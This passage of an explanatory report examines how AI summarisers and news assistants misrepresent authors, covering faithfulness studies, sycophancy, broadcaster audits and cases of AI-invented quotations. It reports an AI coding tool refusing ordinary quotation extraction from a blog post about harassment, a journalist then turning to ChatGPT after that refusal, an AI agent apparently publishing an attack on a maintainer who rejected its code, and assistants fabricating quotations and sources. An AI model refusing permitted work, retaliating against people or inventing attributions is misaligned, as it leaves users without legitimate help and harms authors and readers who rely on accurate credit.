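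The large study closest to this question compares summaries by models and people on general quality. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five collections of sources, including very long documents, scientific papers and European laws. Crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They preferred the human summary to a given model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. This is a problem for authors because readers have less reason to check a summary that reads smoothly.

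Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside knowledge. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models'. This check tests whether a summary is true, not whether it matches what the author wrote, so a summary that silently changed Rivera's mistaken 45% to 40% would pass. When they checked the claims against the sources alone, human summaries scored below the models' average on one collection, science news, where the instructions had invited writers to explain technical terms.

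Models from early 2026 still trailed people on faithfulness, but the size of the gap in overgeneralisation is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but they compared models from 2023 to early 2025, and it would be a mistake to extend the trend to current ones.

### Whether the user's opinion changes the summary

Researchers could directly test whether a summary shifts towards the user's opinion by giving a model Rivera's essay, having one user support the housing rule and another oppose it, and comparing what the two summaries cover. The published experiments are similar, but they mostly test answers to questions rather than summaries.

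*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) examines how models answer health questions from retrieved documents. Every model, on every set of questions, was right most often when the question leaned towards the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned away. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models contradict themselves about a fact when the question changes but the evidence doesn't. It attributes this to false assumptions in the question rather than a tendency to agree with the user. "Why did Rivera find that the rule lowers rents?" contains such an assumption, even though the user who asks it may have no opinion.

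An assistant may also adjust its answers to users' views when they haven't stated them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) described fictional users to ChatGPT without mentioning their politics. ChatGPT inferred their leanings and adjusted its answers to match.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for authors. It reports that when a prompt contains a user's belief and a conflicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models agree with the source more often than with the user. A model should therefore be less likely to misrepresent Rivera's essay when the essay is in the conversation. But this finding concerns conflicting claims, and the selective reply leaves out some of her findings without stating anything false.

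*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a separate form of sycophancy, in which a model leaves out a relevant caveat because raising it would be uncomfortable. It also lists the opposite fault, "false balance toward absent parties", in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. An assistant would have this fault if it wouldn't say Rivera's 45% is wrong because it feared slighting her. Training a model to respect authors could make this fault more common.

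*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) describes 11,776 questions about 368 pairs of treatments and conditions, with matched versions that lean for or against the treatment while the medical evidence stays the same. The missing experiment on summaries could use the same design and would not be hard to run. Researchers could request summaries of the same essay in wording that leans for or against its argument, then count how many of the author's qualifications each summary keeps.

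### Softer tone and new angles

A summary can change a text's tone even when the user expresses no opinion. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older, mostly small models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. In 21.86% of cases, the summary's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the original's. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. About 6% of the summaries also gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the text, which could lead them to underplay a warning that an author leaves for the end.

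Xia and colleagues looked for similar changes in the browser summaries. They labelled each article and its summaries separately, then counted how often a quality of the article weakened in a summary and how often a summary had a quality that the article lacked.

| Quality | Weakened, when the article had it | Added, when the article lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Stance on a political party | 33.0% | 1.6% |
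| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The figures for fear are the least certain, because the automatic labels matched human ones in only 74% of a small sample. Summaries toned down 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think the difference may come from how views were expressed in the articles rather than from bias in the browsers.

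The browser study notes benefits in calmer news but acknowledges that tone conveys urgency and that the summaries reflect journalists' intentions less closely. Losing some slant may not harm the reporter of a routine budget vote, but a columnist's anger about the budget is part of what she said. Frankowska-Takhari noticed this kind of softening in a handful of interview excerpts, and the browser study finds it across thousands of articles.

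Softening can also favour the subject of a complaint. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan compared AI summaries of hotel reviews with the original reviews. The summaries were more positive by 0.23 on the study's sentiment scale, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. The guests who wrote those reviews are absent authors too, and the summaries weaken their warnings about the hotels that other travellers most need to be warned about.

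In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found that models can add an angle to the stories they summarise. They studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 older systems had produced from BBC articles. A jury of three language models labelled whether each summary steered readers towards an interpretation, and the researchers adjusted the results using 320 examples that experts had checked. Larger models often steered readers more than human summarisers did, especially in politics, where about 53% of the human summaries already did so. In one example, a person wrote that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals".

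These results are compatible with the browser study. A writer with only one sentence has to choose an angle, while a longer summary has room to state the facts neutrally. Pastorino and Moosavi also compared the models' summaries with human summaries rather than with the articles, so their results do not show how often a model departed from the reporter's framing.

### Whether citations support their sentences

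Khan and Bhuyan studied citations that a model attaches after writing its answer. Experiments offer less evidence on the separate question of whether the cited text supports the sentence at all.

Bednar (2025), in *GenAI summaries of articles*, gave GPT seven articles on technology and security in healthcare, both as links and as pasted text, and asked for short summaries with references. He also requested summaries of five books. He then reread the sources several times and listed 39 errors. Several sentences cited a 2017 review of cybersecurity for points about phishing and European data protection law, but the review mentions neither. Another sentence attributed a warning about hacked pacemakers to an article, though Bednar traces the warning to a 2014 Reuters report. This error credited authors with a claim they had not made and left the reporter uncredited. GPT also summarised three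 books without having their text.

Bednar was collecting errors, so his 39 examples do not give an error rate. The browser study gives a rough estimate. When a summary covers one article, every sentence in effect cites that article, and the study found that about one sentence in six lacked full support. Medical writers misquote their sources at a similar rate, but the two studies count different things.

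A citation can also credit the source correctly but do little to help readers catch a distortion. In Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission*, Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a king's debate with a monk. ChatGPT and Claude linked to the top of a long web page, so a reader would have to search the whole text to check a line. Copilot added 13 sources that Ross had not asked for.

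### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest tested remedy is to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. A lower temperature makes the writing less varied, and many chat products do not let users change the setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, though they did not test this.

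Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies. One divides a text into thirds, summarises each part and joins the results, so the ending gets as much room as the opening. This could preserve a warning that comes late in the text, but it also gives a third of the space to an ending that contains only acknowledgements. Another makes words with negative associations less likely. That may stop a model from making a neutral interview sound negative, but it would be a poor way to summarise an angry one. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, none of the remedies worked for every model and task, and some made the models less reliable in other respects.

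Having a model check its own work helps only partly. Liu and colleagues tried prompts that told models to correct themselves, but people still did better on faithfulness. Ross asked Copilot to compare its summary with the Buddhist text and list what was missing. Copilot correctly reported that most of the story was missing, but its list omitted a female follower, the only woman who takes an active part in the narrative. All three assistants had also left her out of their summaries. A model that treats a detail as unimportant when writing a summary may well do the same when checking it.

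*REFER* (2025) proposes dividing summarization among four models. The first counts how often each opinion occurs in a set of texts, the second writes the summary, the third compares it with the counts, and the fourth revises it. This suits a hundred hotel reviews, though each summary takes several model runs. The method is less suited to rare testimony, because even a serious complaint will have a low count if only one person makes it.

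A program can check quotations with less effort. The model copies out the sentences that contain the main findings and qualifications. The program searches the source for each one and rejects any it cannot find, and the model writes its summary from the rest. This would always catch the invented quotation attributed to Rivera, but it would miss the selective reply, because a model could copy her sentence about the two successful towns and leave out the one about the other three. A developer would still need a coverage check. The method also makes answers slower and more cluttered, and the extra quotation could conflict with rules against copying. Its effect on overgeneralisation seems untested.

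### Readers' decisions and authors' judgement

Most of these experiments measure texts rather than their effects on readers. UC San Diego describes an exception, in which researchers recruited 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them, and asked whether they would buy the product. Participants said yes in 84% of cases after reading summaries, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points.

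The researchers chose summaries that changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive, so the result shows how much a badly altered summary can influence people, not how much an average one does. Participants spent no money, and a headset is a low-stakes purchase. The experiment also can't show whether a reviewer, or an essayist like Rivera, loses reputation, readers or income when a summary misrepresents her.

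The authors' own views are also missing. Crowd workers, specialists and other models judged the summaries, and they may disagree with an author about what matters most. Before showing an author any summary, researchers could ask her to list the points a fair one must keep, then score coverage against her list. Her list would be useful evidence but not conclusive, since she might include a point that her text never makes. Some scientific papers already include a similar list of their contributions. In *SciZoom*, the papers' authors wrote about a third of these lists, and a model wrote the rest. But scientists use such lists to advertise what they achieved, so the lists may omit the qualifications that summaries tend to lose.

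## Audits of assistants in everyday use

A laboratory test of a model can be a poor guide to the product people use, because a company adds its own search tool and instructions and may change both at any time. An *audit* tests the finished product by asking it questions and checking the answers. It shows how often the product answered badly, but usually not why, and its numbers apply only to the versions tested.

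### What 271 journalists found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is one of the largest audits. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news.

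Each prompt also told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, and they lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists from each broadcaster then rated the answers on five criteria:

- *Accuracy*: whether the facts are right and any direct quotations match the source.
- *Sourcing*: whether the cited sources support the claims.
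- *Opinion and fact*: whether a reader can tell which is which, and whose opinion it is.
- *Editorialisation*: whether the answer adds a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
- *Context*: whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer without being misled.

The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant factual error was one that could materially mislead the reader. They rated 3,062 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22% of answers, but they differed widely in other ways.

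| Answers with a significant issue | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Editorialisation, where the answer used the broadcaster's content | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Direct quotations, where the answer had any | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |

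Missing links largely explain Gemini's sourcing score. The study counted an answer with no link to a specific page as a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. In 54% of its answers, Gemini also named the broadcaster as a source without linking to it. In an answer to CBC about the Los Angeles fires, for instance, it described what "CBC News reports highlight" but linked to five pages from other organisations. The EBU suspects that the study's instruction to use the broadcaster's sources caused this. Few people type such an instruction, so Gemini's ordinary users may have seen the problem less often.

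### Errors about the world and errors about a source

The EBU's 2025 press release, *Largest study of its kind*, announced in its full title that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, which overstates the problem for authors. The 45% includes answers with missing links, outdated facts or too little background, many of which don't misrepresent anyone's work. A better figure for authors is 15%, the share of answers drawing on a broadcaster's content that got that content or quotations from it significantly wrong.

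The EBU's appendix helps separate the two kinds of error. Apart from errors in quotations, journalists found significant factual errors in 464 answers. In 288 of these, at least one error concerned something the assistant had cited from the broadcaster. The other 176 answers had errors only about the world or somebody else's work.

In late May 2025, Gemini told Dutch journalists that Francis was the current pope. He had died in April, so the answer misinformed its users, but it cited no article and misrepresented no author. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, ChatGPT replied that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. It cited an SRF article that said the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. ChatGPT's sentence may well be true of the EU, and a fact-checker who never opened the article might approve it, but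 it misrepresents what SRF reported.

Some errors both mislead the reader and misrepresent the source. Copilot told the BBC that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006, nearly 20 years earlier. By presenting the article as current, Copilot made the BBC seem wrong about the present. Giving the article's date would have protected both the reader and the BBC.

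Assistants also attributed other people's opinions to the broadcasters that had reported them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. It also told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that "according to VRT NWS" there would have been no AI revolution without Nvidia, but VRT was quoting an economist. Public broadcasters are especially sensitive to this because audiences expect them to be impartial, but any writer could object. If Rivera's essay quoted a landlord calling the housing rule a disaster, an assistant could make the same mistake by reporting that Rivera called it one.

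One failure of context closely resembles the selective account of Rivera's five towns. ChatGPT told VRT that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would think the researchers had found an effect in about 11% of the cases they studied, when the true figure was 86%.

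### Misquotations

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 128 had significant problems with those quotations. Of these, 87 cited the broadcaster's content as the source. These figures count answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counts once.

Many of the bad quotations would be easy to catch. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, it supplied quotations attributed to a trade union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it also reworded a real remark by the union's leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Under the majority's rule in *Masson*, the change might be excusable, because the meaning is much the same. It was also unnecessary, since the article Perplexity cited contained the leader's exact words.

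Another altered quotation would fail even the majority's test. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a verdict on Turkey. ChatGPT accurately quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the minister. A program that only searched the article for the words would have passed this quotation, so a good check also has to confirm who said them.

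### What changed after the BBC's first study

The BBC ran an earlier round alone, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing the results in February 2025. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the second round, it found them in 37% of the 237 answers it rated. This 37% is the figure to compare with the earlier 51%, because the second round's overall 45% includes other languages and broadcasters.

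The method changed between the rounds, however. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. The 22 broadcasters also had to agree on their questions further in advance, so the second round probably had fewer questions about stories still unfolding, which assistants handle badly. The free versions may have worsened the second round's results, while the change in questions may have improved them. The EBU reasonably treats the comparison as a sign of only the general direction.

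The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the number without any direct links fell from 25 to 1. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Gemini's accuracy improved a great deal, but its rate of sourcing problems stayed at about 47%.

### The broadcasters' stake in the result

Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. In the report that presented the results, the EBU asked for more control over how AI companies use its members' work and for prominent links to that work. It was also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws against the companies, and a high error rate helps that campaign.

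The journalists also knew whose content was at issue, because each prompt named their employer and one criterion covered judgements attributed to it. This could have made them harsher. NOS, a Dutch broadcaster, objected when ChatGPT referred to "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might take "positive" as the broadcaster's opinion. A magazine with an open political viewpoint would probably not have objected.

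The study's design addresses part of the objection. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists and gave them written definitions and worked examples. They chose questions that audiences really ask, regardless of difficulty. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that the evidence supported every significant issue, and a central team checked the data again. But the checkers, like the journalists, worked for the broadcasters or their alliance, and hiding the assistants' names does not prevent bias in favour of an employer.

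Journalists from the organisation cited also make useful raters, since people at SVT are well placed to know whether SVT criticised Orbán. A fairer design would have added raters from outside the industry and compared their scores. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU accepts that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain some of this variation.

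The broadcasters' stake in the results is more reason to doubt the overall level of 45% than the differences between products. A journalist who disliked all AI companies would have had no reason to mark Gemini down for sourcing five times as often as Perplexity, particularly without knowing which product had written each answer. Some of the evidence also needs hardly any judgement, since anyone can count links or check whether a quotation appears in the article it is attributed to.

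The study lacks a human comparison because nobody asked the same journalists to rate explainers by their own or rival newsrooms on the same scale. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations make these errors too, and argues that they have procedures for finding and correcting them.

### A catalogue of errors

The broadcasters also sorted the problems they had found into 38 types, which they describe in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

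| Group | Number of types | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Invented facts, misreported sources, outdated information, wrong order of events, wrong causes, wrong scope, confused people or places, bad logic |
| Direct quotations | 4 | Invented words, altered words, the wrong speaker, missing quotation marks |
| Context | 3 | Missing facts, missing viewpoints, irrelevant material |
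| Opinion and fact | 2 | Opinion presented as fact, opinion attributed to the wrong person |
| Editorialisation | 1 | The assistant's own judgements, not marked as its own |
| Sourcing | 14 | Missing, irrelevant, outdated, partisan or invented sources, and false statements about where information came from |
| Operation | 6 | Sensitivity to the user's wording, needless refusals, breaches of journalistic ethics, the wrong language, an unsuitable tone, overconfidence |

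Overgeneralisation is a form of wrong scope. In the toolkit's example, ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when seven was the figure for the UK alone.

Some of the sourcing errors harm authors in ways that an ordinary accuracy check would miss. Perplexity wrongly told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had published nothing on why people hate Tesla. Gemini linked to nonexistent articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted them. Perplexity also credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies, so the agencies' reporters got less credit than they deserved.

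The EBU says that its entry on sensitivity to wording has the weakest evidence. The entry covers answers that an assistant tailors inappropriately to the way a user phrases a question, which includes sycophancy. The study was not designed to test leading questions, so the toolkit offers its examples only as suggestions. In one example, a Canadian broadcaster asked whether Trump was starting a trade war and was told that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while a Belgian broadcaster was told that the main target was the European Union. But the Canadian answer came from ChatGPT and the Belgian one from Perplexity, and the languages also differed, so the contrast might have nothing to do with either user.

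### Tracing a passage to its source

The broadcasters tested whether an assistant's sources supported its answers. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and took an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results. They asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

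The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers, and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, which is less convenient for users but better for publishers than crediting the wrong publisher. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more right answers and also more wrong ones.

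Even when a tool identified an excerpt correctly, its link did not always lead to the publisher. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. Other tools linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News. Licensing deals did not guarantee correct identification. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had a deal with OpenAI through its owner, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified best.

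The researchers accept that the task may not be typical of how people use these tools. Someone who asks an assistant about the news does not usually have a paragraph from an unknown article, and an assistant that has just fetched a page already has its address. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary answers credit the wrong publisher. It is better evidence about the remedy that Earp and colleagues propose for ideas like Smith's, which is to search for earlier work that resembles an AI-written passage. In early 2025, these tools often failed at an easier version of that search, in which they had the author's exact words. The researchers ran each query only once, and an assistant may answer differently the next time.

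### Audits from 2026

There seems to be no newer round of the broadcasters' study and no repeat of the Tow Center's test. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the broadcasters' figures from October 2025. The main results of both studies therefore describe products from the first half of 2025. ChatGPT's free version had already moved to GPT-5 by the time the broadcasters published.

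The audits published in 2026 tested other things. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news between 9 and 22 February 2026. Many scored above 90%, but they did worse in Hindi, and their accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. This is better evidence on sensitivity to wording than anything in the toolkit, and it matters to authors because a user who half remembers an essay will often ask about something its author did not quite say.

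Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports another favourable result. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR had also taken part in the broadcasters' study, so its stake in the result evidently did not stop it from publishing findings favourable to chatbots.

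Both audits tested factual knowledge. A chatbot can choose the right answer from a list, or reject a false story, and still attribute the facts to a newspaper that never reported them. The high scores are good news for users, but they don't show that the 15% rate of misrepresented content has fallen.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University, is the closest thing to a new audit on authors' behalf. It put questions on 2,267 Canadian news stories to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with web search switched off. When a story was old enough to have been in a model's training data, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% neither named a source nor suggested where to look. A model answering from its training data often cannot identify which newspaper its information came from, and the information may have come from a news agency or Wikipedia,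 but the model could still have told the user where to check.

With web search switched on, Bridgman and Owen asked the models about 140 articles from February 2026. The models linked to at least one Canadian news site in 52% of their answers, but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. That second rate ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, it rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. The models can evidently name their sources, so leaving the names out is a choice that developers could reverse.

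The same audit tried to measure substitution by judging whether an answer covered enough of an article's distinctive reporting to reduce a reader's need to visit the source. By that measure, ChatGPT's answers did so in 54% of cases and Gemini's in 81%. Paywalls made little difference, mostly because the models could find the same story elsewhere. The models covered 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones.

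For these results, the researchers judged texts, partly with the help of a language model, and did not observe readers. Claude was the main AI tool throughout the project and also one of the four models tested. The researchers accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may display names and links differently.

### Links that few people follow

To find out whether an answer replaces an article, researchers need to watch what readers do next. The best measurement comes from Google's search page rather than from a chatbot. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results when there was no summary. Searches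 that produce a summary may differ from those that do not, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

Evidence about chatbots is weaker because it mostly relies on what people say they do. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say this, so the share of citations that anybody follows may be far lower. Dislike of publishers' websites may be one reason. In interviews for two small studies described in Columbia Journalism Review, people said they preferred AI tools to these sites, which they found full of advertisements and paywalls.

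A link can credit an author even if few people follow it. Few readers look up a scholar's footnotes, but the scholar has still credited her sources by making them easy to find. It would also be unfair to make developers' duty depend on whether readers click, since developers cannot make anyone do so.

Unlike many AI citations, a footnote usually prints the author's name, so a reader who glances at it learns whose work it is without going to the library. With a small citation number, of the kind Vincent criticised, she has to click to find out. The gap between linking to sources in 52% of answers and naming them in 28% is therefore a failure of credit, and low click rates make it worse. An assistant could fix most of this by writing "Rivera found" or "Radio-Canada reports" in the sentence itself and linking to the right page.

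A link is also a poor safeguard against distortion. The broadcasters' journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the cited pages often did not contain the claims. A user with a quick question will not spend hours checking the answer, so a developer cannot leave that work to her.

An assistant that names Rivera and links to her essay has credited her even if nobody opens the link. But more prominent credit will do little about substitution, because it can win back only the readers who would have visited the source if they had known whose work they were reading.

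## What happens to authors: cases and surveys

An audit counts an assistant's mistakes but does not track what happens to the people it misquotes. In each of two cases from early 2026, a person wrote about finding false quotations under their own name. Both cases began when a journalist used AI tools to work through someone else's writing.

### Ars Technica and the missing quotations

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision. A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh described the affair on his blog, and the technology site Ars Technica covered it on 13 February. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About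 AI Generated Article* points out that nobody could tell from the public evidence whether the agent had acted alone or a person was behind it.

The Ars article quoted Shambaugh and cited his blog, but the blog did not contain the quotations. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, explained how this happened in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints. He was in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft from the day before. By his account, he took these steps:

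1. He asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from the post and list it for his outline.
2. The tool refused because the post described harassment, which its content rules restricted.
3. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why the tool had refused.
4. During that conversation he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of the words themselves, and it went into his notes.
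5. He wrote from the notes without checking them against the blog.

Edwards had asked for exact quotations from the tool that refused, not from ChatGPT. He does not say in his statement whether ChatGPT put quotation marks around its paraphrase. If it did, ChatGPT invented the quotations and Edwards failed to catch them. Otherwise, ChatGPT may only have restated a post he had given it, and the false attribution was his. Either way, ChatGPT had the source text, so retrieval alone would not have prevented the error. Searching the blog for each quotation would have, and Aftermath notes that the post was only a couple of pages long.

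Readers of Ars noticed the false quotations, and so did Shambaugh, their supposed author. He wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars had never contacted him. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open the page and had made up something plausible. Edwards later gave a different explanation. Authors can easily recognise words they didn't write, but they can't see how those words were produced.

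One of the false quotations had Shambaugh warning that agents can publish stories about individuals "at scale". He does think something like this, and he warned of harassment at scale in the post in which he complained about the misquotation. The quotation might pass the majority's test in *Masson*. He objected anyway, partly because the invented words were now part of the public record about him.

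Ars removed the article the same Friday, according to 404 Media, though TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to Sunday, when the site published an editor's note. In the note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations a serious failure and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. The site's policy allowed AI-generated material only if it was labelled and used for demonstration. Edwards took full responsibility and said his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error. Ars later fired Edwards and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

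Aftermath criticised the site for deleting the article, since news organisations normally correct a story and leave it up. Anyone who read the article on Friday and later went back to it would have found an error page. Shambaugh corrected part of the record himself by reprinting one of the quotations on his blog and labelling it a misquotation.

### A paraphrase of nothing

Peter Vandermeersch is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. By early 2026 he was Mediahuis's fellow in "journalism and society" and wrote a newsletter about the profession. In one piece he discussed *Journalism 2050*, an issue produced by CJR and the Tow Center, and quoted eight commentators. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, could not find any of the quotations in the issue or anywhere else, so he contacted the publishers.

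One of the eight people was a Tow Center writer who wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) and cohosts the *Journalism 2050* podcast. The writer had not used the quoted words on the podcast and, after a long search, could not find them anywhere else. Google's AI Overview suggested another person's speech as the source, but it quoted the writer on a different subject. A person who often speaks in public may have to search years of talks and interviews before confidently denying a false quotation.

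On 19 March, NRC published an investigation into its former editor, Vandermeersch. It found dozens of false quotations in 15 of the 53 articles it examined, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements (Desmarais, *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, 2026). Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, and its chief executive said he had not followed the company's rules on diligence, human oversight and transparency (The Journal, *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*). The company removed eight of his articles from the *Irish Independent*'s website and app (The Irish Times, *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material in his work*, 2026).

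Vandermeersch said he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook to summarise long reports, and had trusted the summaries. He called this careless and wrong. He also admitted that he had learned the previous year that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, and that he had not corrected them. He thought he should have presented the statements as paraphrases.

The Tow Center writer rejected that explanation, because a paraphrase has to restate something the person said. Rewording a misquotation as a paraphrase corrects it only when the person said something close to it. "Shambaugh warned that agents can publish stories about individuals at scale" would be a reasonable report of his opinion without quotation marks around his supposed words. The Tow Center writer, however, would still appear to hold a view about "immersive knowledge" that the writer had never expressed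 and considered asinine.

CJR also objected that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability. This is a fair complaint against a professional journalist, whose job includes checking quotations and who, in this case, had repeatedly warned colleagues about the same mistake. The essay also puts some of the blame on publishers, for assuming that technology companies that offer to help journalism will do so. But the developer is responsible too. Vandermeersch used these products for summaries, as advertised, and got invented quotations. Mediahuis and Ars could discipline their own writers, but this did not protect the next person the same tools misquote.

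Both cases came to light because the quotations were on public websites, where other people could check them. Shambaugh had a widely read blog and the Tow Center writer had a column in a journalism magazine, so each could publish a reply. Someone whom an assistant misquotes in a private conversation would have neither advantage. We can therefore learn very little from public cases about how often misquotation happens or how it affects less prominent authors. Even the figure of 15 articles out of 53 reflects one writer's habits, not the error rate of the tools he used.

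### The abstract behind a tab

In other disputes, authors have objected to a product's design, whether or not the product made a mistake. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, runs a large digital library of research papers. Shortly before the end of 2025, it added an AI-generated summary to papers' pages. The summary appeared first, and readers had to click a tab to see the authors' own abstract.

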